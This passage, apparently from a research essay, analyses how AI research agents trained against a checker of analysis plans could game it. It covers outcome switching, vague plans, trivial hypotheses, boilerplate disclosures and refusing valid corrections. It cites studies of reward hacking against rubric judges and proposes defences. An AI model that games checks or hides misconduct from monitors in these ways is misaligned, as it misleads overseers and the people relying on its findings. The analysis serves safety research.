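Another agent also names one outcome but, if that test fails, reports any of the other nine that is significant. The chance that it switches is 0.95 × (1 − 0.95^9), or about 0.35. Each switch earns 1 for the finding and loses 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 on average, for a net −0.6. The expected reward is

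0.05 + 0.35 × (−0.6) ≈ −0.16

A third agent registers a plan to test whether the programme improves "any of the ten outcomes". Its chance of getting at least one positive result is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40. The plan covers whichever outcome it reports, so the checker flags nothing.

| Strategy | Chance of reporting a false finding | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a specific plan | 5% | 0.05 |
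| Switch outcomes if the planned test fails | 40% | −0.16 |
| Follow a vague plan covering all ten outcomes | 40% | 0.40 |
| Follow the vague plan, with a correction for ten tests | 5% | 0.05 |

Training on this reward would stop the agent from switching outcomes, as the checker's designers intended, but it would also teach the agent to write vague plans. If the agent had followed specific plans before, its rate of false findings would rise from 5% to 40%, and the checker would flag nothing. The last row uses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.005 for each outcome, which removes the advantage of the vague plan.

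A larger penalty can deter switching, but it doesn't help with vagueness. Switching is unprofitable whenever recall multiplied by the penalty is more than 1, so a penalty of 2 requires recall above 50%. The best models that Baumgärtner and Gurevych tested found only 46.7% of real mismatches between papers and code. At that recall, the switching agent would earn about 0.07, slightly more than the honest one. A penalty of 10 would make switching unprofitable, but the agent with the vague plan would still earn 0.40.

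A larger penalty also increases the reward lost to each false alarm. If the checker wrongly flagged 5% of honest reports, following a specific plan would earn −0.05 with a penalty of 2 and −0.45 with a penalty of 10. A vague plan contains fewer commitments that could trigger a false alarm, so an agent could learn to write vague plans even if it never switched outcomes.

### Three more predictions

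The same reasoning predicts other unwanted habits, such as choosing hypotheses that are almost certain to succeed. The agent could register the prediction that workers who slept longer in week 7 also slept longer in week 8. If the test has a 99% chance of a positive result, the plan earns 0.99 on average. A plan to test a new idea that has a 10% chance of being true, with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, earns only 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.125. The trivial plan can be specific and the agent can follow it exactly, so neither a plan checker nor a test for vagueness would flag it.

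Rewarding agents only for adherence, and not for positive findings, has a similar problem, because training would favour short, easy plans. Suppose each commitment in a plan carries an independent 2% risk of an accidental deviation or a false flag. A plan with five commitments then has a 90% chance of a clean verdict, while one with forty has a 45% chance.

A second prediction is that agents may use disclosure to avoid penalties. If the checker waives the penalty for any deviation that the report admits, an agent can try all ten outcomes, switch to a positive one, disclose the change and earn 0.40, as much as with a vague plan. It might also add a standard sentence to every report stating that outcomes and exclusions "may differ from the plan". This could satisfy a checker that looks only for a disclosure, even though readers couldn't tell from it whether anything had changed.

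Penalising disclosed deviations too would lead to the third habit, refusing to make changes that improve the study. An agent that found eleven workers recorded as sleeping 24 hours a night would face an expected penalty of 1.6 for removing them. Removing them can raise its chance of a positive finding by at most 1, so the penalty would always outweigh the gain and the agent would keep the false data.

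Following a poor plan can worsen an agent's performance even without such training. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of a coding agent with four language models and eight versions of a plan. The standard plan helped the agent fix more software problems, but a poor plan led to worse results than no plan. Periodic reminders of the plan reduced violations and could improve success, so encouraging agents to follow the plan is useful when the plan is good.

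### What researchers have observed in training

A limited search of preprints published since June 2025 found no study that trained an agent against a checker of analysis plans. Vague plans, trivial hypotheses, routine disclosures and refused corrections are therefore predicted effects of such training, and the evidence for them comes from other kinds of training.

The closest case is *Plan Before Search* (2026), which trains agents to answer questions by searching for documents. The agent writes a plan first, and part of its reward is an F1 score for the overlap in wording between each step of the plan and the agent's later reasoning. To avoid giving extra reward for repeating the plan word for word, the method gives full marks for any overlap above a set threshold, but an exact copy still earns full marks. *PilotRL* (2025) also rewards agents for adhering to a plan, along with correct formatting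 and success at the task. Neither system rewards agents for sticking to a planned statistical analysis.

Yang and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained models using a learned reward model, which stands in for people's judgement of an answer. A separate "gold" reward model scored the results. As training continued, the gold score rose, peaked and then fell, even though training was still pushing up the original reward.

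Yang and colleagues found the same curve when a judge scored answers against written criteria. They trained small language models to answer medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded answers to questions from a separate benchmark to give a "gold" score. On the medical questions, the largest model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On the science questions, the gold score fell 21.5 points from its peak, to about 46% at step 600. By then, the answers were largely repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met criteria about structure but added little content.

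The gold judge is also a language model and can be wrong, but a constant bias would only shift its whole curve up or down. It couldn't make that curve fall while the other curve rose.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated two causes of this divergence, one of which is a judge that applies the criteria badly. At each checkpoint, they measured how often three stronger models all rejected credit that the training judge had newly given. With a weak judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

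The judge's mistakes fell into three groups of roughly equal size. It gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, left the required point unstated, or merely covered a related topic. A plan checker could easily make the same mistakes, for example by accepting a plan that names the primary outcome but not its time point.

The other cause is incomplete criteria, which a better judge doesn't fix. In the medical run with the strong judge, three leading models preferred the trained model's answers for 85.8% of questions when they used the criteria, but preferred the *untrained* model's answers for 78.4% when they didn't. Training had raised completeness by about one point on a seven-point scale but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.9. Similarly, a checker that applies its rules perfectly will still reward a vague plan if none of the rules covers vagueness.

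Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the grading criteria may explain this. About 90% of the weight in the medical and scientific criteria rewarded answers for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% penalised errors or unwanted content. They note that a model can meet safety criteria by adding boilerplate disclaimers. This makes the prediction about routine disclosure more plausible, but their evidence on the cause is correlational, and the disclaimers were not about analysis plans.

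### Training models to write research plans

*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) applies more directly to research planning. The researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter language model to write plans for research goals taken from published papers. A frozen copy of the original model graded each plan on ten criteria drawn from the source paper. A plan met a criterion only if the relevant part also satisfied seven general guidelines, including one that required a detailed, specific solution.

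The copy's grades kept rising throughout training, but from about step 120 the grades from a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4, no longer kept pace, so the team used the version from step 100. In early experiments, the plans had also become much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to mention whatever the grader checks for. The team therefore limited plans to 750 words.

In this study, training made plans more specific, contrary to the prediction above that they would become vaguer. We would expect this when plans are rewarded for detail. But after about step 140, the stronger grader's specificity scores stopped rising, and the later plans contained more superfluous detail.

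Experts in machine learning compared plans for 100 goals and preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. They thought it addressed the requirements better and proposed a more thorough investigation. However, they found it clearer to execute only 43.7% of the time and more feasible only 36.4% of the time. A plan can evidently be more detailed without being easier to carry out, and ease of execution matters more for checking. Nobody ran the planned studies, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have followed its own plans.

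None of these studies tests whether training would lead agents to choose trivial hypotheses or refuse useful deviations. A method from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) could help test all four predictions. They give a judge a known bias and watch when a model in training starts to exploit it. Researchers could similarly build a plan checker that ignores vagueness and measure how quickly agents begin to write vague plans.

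### CONFIRM's revision experiment

An agent can also adapt to a checker without training, by trying again. Wei and colleagues tested this with CONFIRM, the brain-imaging system whose fixed gates determine whether an agent may report a finding. They gave GPT-5.5 the 215 claims withheld under the strictest standard and let it propose up to five revised analyses per claim in each of three rounds. It could, for example, add a missing adjustment variable or refine the outcome, but it could not change the expected direction, the datasets or the thresholds. Every analysis it tried counted towards the correction for multiple tests.

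The team compared three kinds of feedback: a notice only that the claim had failed, the same notice plus a critique the model wrote itself, and a diagnosis that named the failed gates.

| Feedback | Revisions tested | Revisions that passed on the search data | Original claims with a passing revision | Passing revisions that held on holdout data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure only | 3,073 | 49 | 9% | 7% |
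| Self-critique | 2,161 | 54 | 11% | 9% |
| Diagnosis | 2,971 | 70 | 11% | 17% |

(The last column covers only the passing revisions that the team could test on holdout data.)

The diagnosis produced the most passing revisions, but the share of original claims with at least one passing revision was no larger than with self-critique. The diagnosis mostly helped the model find more passing revisions for the same small group of claims.

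Some of the rescues were sound. For the withheld claim that older people have larger ventricles, the model proposed two valid revisions that adjusted for software version, and both held up on the holdout data.

Overall, 83% of the tested revisions failed on the holdout samples, but these samples were often too small to pass the power gate, so a failure doesn't show that a claim was false. Claims that CONFIRM had confirmed at the first attempt are a fairer baseline, and only 25% of them passed every gate again, compared with 17% of the revisions. This suggests that a pass after repeated revision is somewhat weaker evidence than a pass at the first attempt.

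The team also let the model try to get the 150 deliberately flawed controls to pass, with up to ten revisions in each of ten rounds. None of the 10,716 revisions it tested passed. The correction makes the threshold stricter with each attempt, which helps explain this result. Attempts on the same control are closely related, so the result is better read as zero successes in 150 cases, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2%.

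This experiment involved search rather than training, because GPT-5.5's parameters never changed and the feedback on one claim appeared only in the prompts for revising that claim. A trained agent would carry a successful trick from one study to thousands of others. It could also learn to write different plans from the start, whereas here the question was already fixed. The gates' resistance to 10,716 attempts is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they would withstand training. Siow and colleagues gave research agents live feedback, but they also left the underlying models unchanged.

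### Keeping the checker out of training

The simplest remedy is to use the checker only for evaluation. Its verdicts then remain informative because training has not favoured ways around it. Goel and colleagues used their stronger grader this way to choose the version from step 100. However, the agent then gets no direct training in following its plan.

Developers can still undermine the separation by accident. If they produce 20 versions of an agent and release the one with the fewest flags, they have selected for clean verdicts, and that version may be the one that writes the vaguest plans. They would need another checker, or human auditors, for the final evaluation.

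If the verdict must be part of the reward, developers can vary the checks and keep them hidden. Yang and colleagues tested something similar by ignoring a random share of the criteria at each training step, so that no shortcut earned a reward every time. With about half the criteria removed, the largest model's average gold score late in training rose from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points without the change. Each condition had only one run, so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

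Overlapping criteria weaken this method. If three criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria together worked better. Rotation has a more basic limit for a plan checker. If the plan permits all ten outcomes, the agent passes every check of whether it reported a permitted outcome, whichever checks are active.

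A stronger checker could also audit runs occasionally. If it audits 10% of runs and catches 80% of the switches in them, the penalty in the worked example would have to exceed 12.5 to deter switching. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) tested limited audits while training models on programming problems. With one way of allocating the audits, a budget of 0.2 suppressed reward hacking and a budget of 0.1 did not. Raising the penalty at the lower budget suppressed hacking for about 15 steps, but hacking then rose again to 7.9%. More auditing seems safer than relying on a severe penalty.

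More generally, training an agent against a monitor can teach it to hide misconduct from the monitor instead of avoiding it.

### Changing what the reward pays for

The worked example goes wrong mainly because only positive findings earn anything. Suppose a properly reported null result earns *n*, where a positive finding still earns 1. The specific plan then earns 0.05 + 0.95*n* and the vague one about 0.40 + 0.60*n*, so

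advantage of the vague plan ≈ 0.35 × (1 − *n*)

Giving a null result a reward of 0.8 reduces the advantage to 0.07, and rewarding both results equally removes it. The null result must come from a well-run study, or the agent could collect the reward by testing five workers and finding nothing. Requiring a minimum chance of detecting a modest effect, set before the run, would prevent that.

The reward can also favour plans that are more specific. Goel and colleagues' results suggest that this works up to a point, but that a model judge eventually rewards padding. A deterministic measure, such as whether two independent programs written from the plan give the same result, would be harder to satisfy with padding.

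Correcting for every analysis the plan permits gives the agent another reason to be specific. Suppose the programme has a modest effect on hours of sleep and none on the other nine outcomes. A plan that names hours of sleep has a 74% chance of a positive finding. The vague plan has an 84% chance without a correction, but only about 44% with one. An agent rewarded for positive findings would do better to name a single outcome if it was at least 57% sure which one the programme affects. If it was less sure, it would have a legitimate reason to list several and accept the stricter threshold.

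Scoring findings on holdout data reduces the reward for luck. A finding with no real effect behind it has only a 2.5% chance of reaching significance in the same direction in a new sample. The vague plan's reward falls from 0.40 to 0.01, and its advantage over the specific plan almost disappears. But a real effect can also fail in a small holdout sample, as many of CONFIRM's confirmed claims did. This reward would therefore push agents towards large, obvious effects.

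The holdout data also become less useful with repeated use. If thousands of training runs reuse the same sample, the agent can gradually learn from the rewards which outcomes do well in that sample. Developers could avoid this by training on simulated studies, with new data for every run. They would know whether each simulated programme worked and could reward the correct conclusion, positive or null.

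None of these changes stops an agent from choosing a trivial hypothesis, which is easy to specify, easy to test as planned and likely to hold in new data. A person can prevent that by choosing the research question and letting the agent plan how to answer it.
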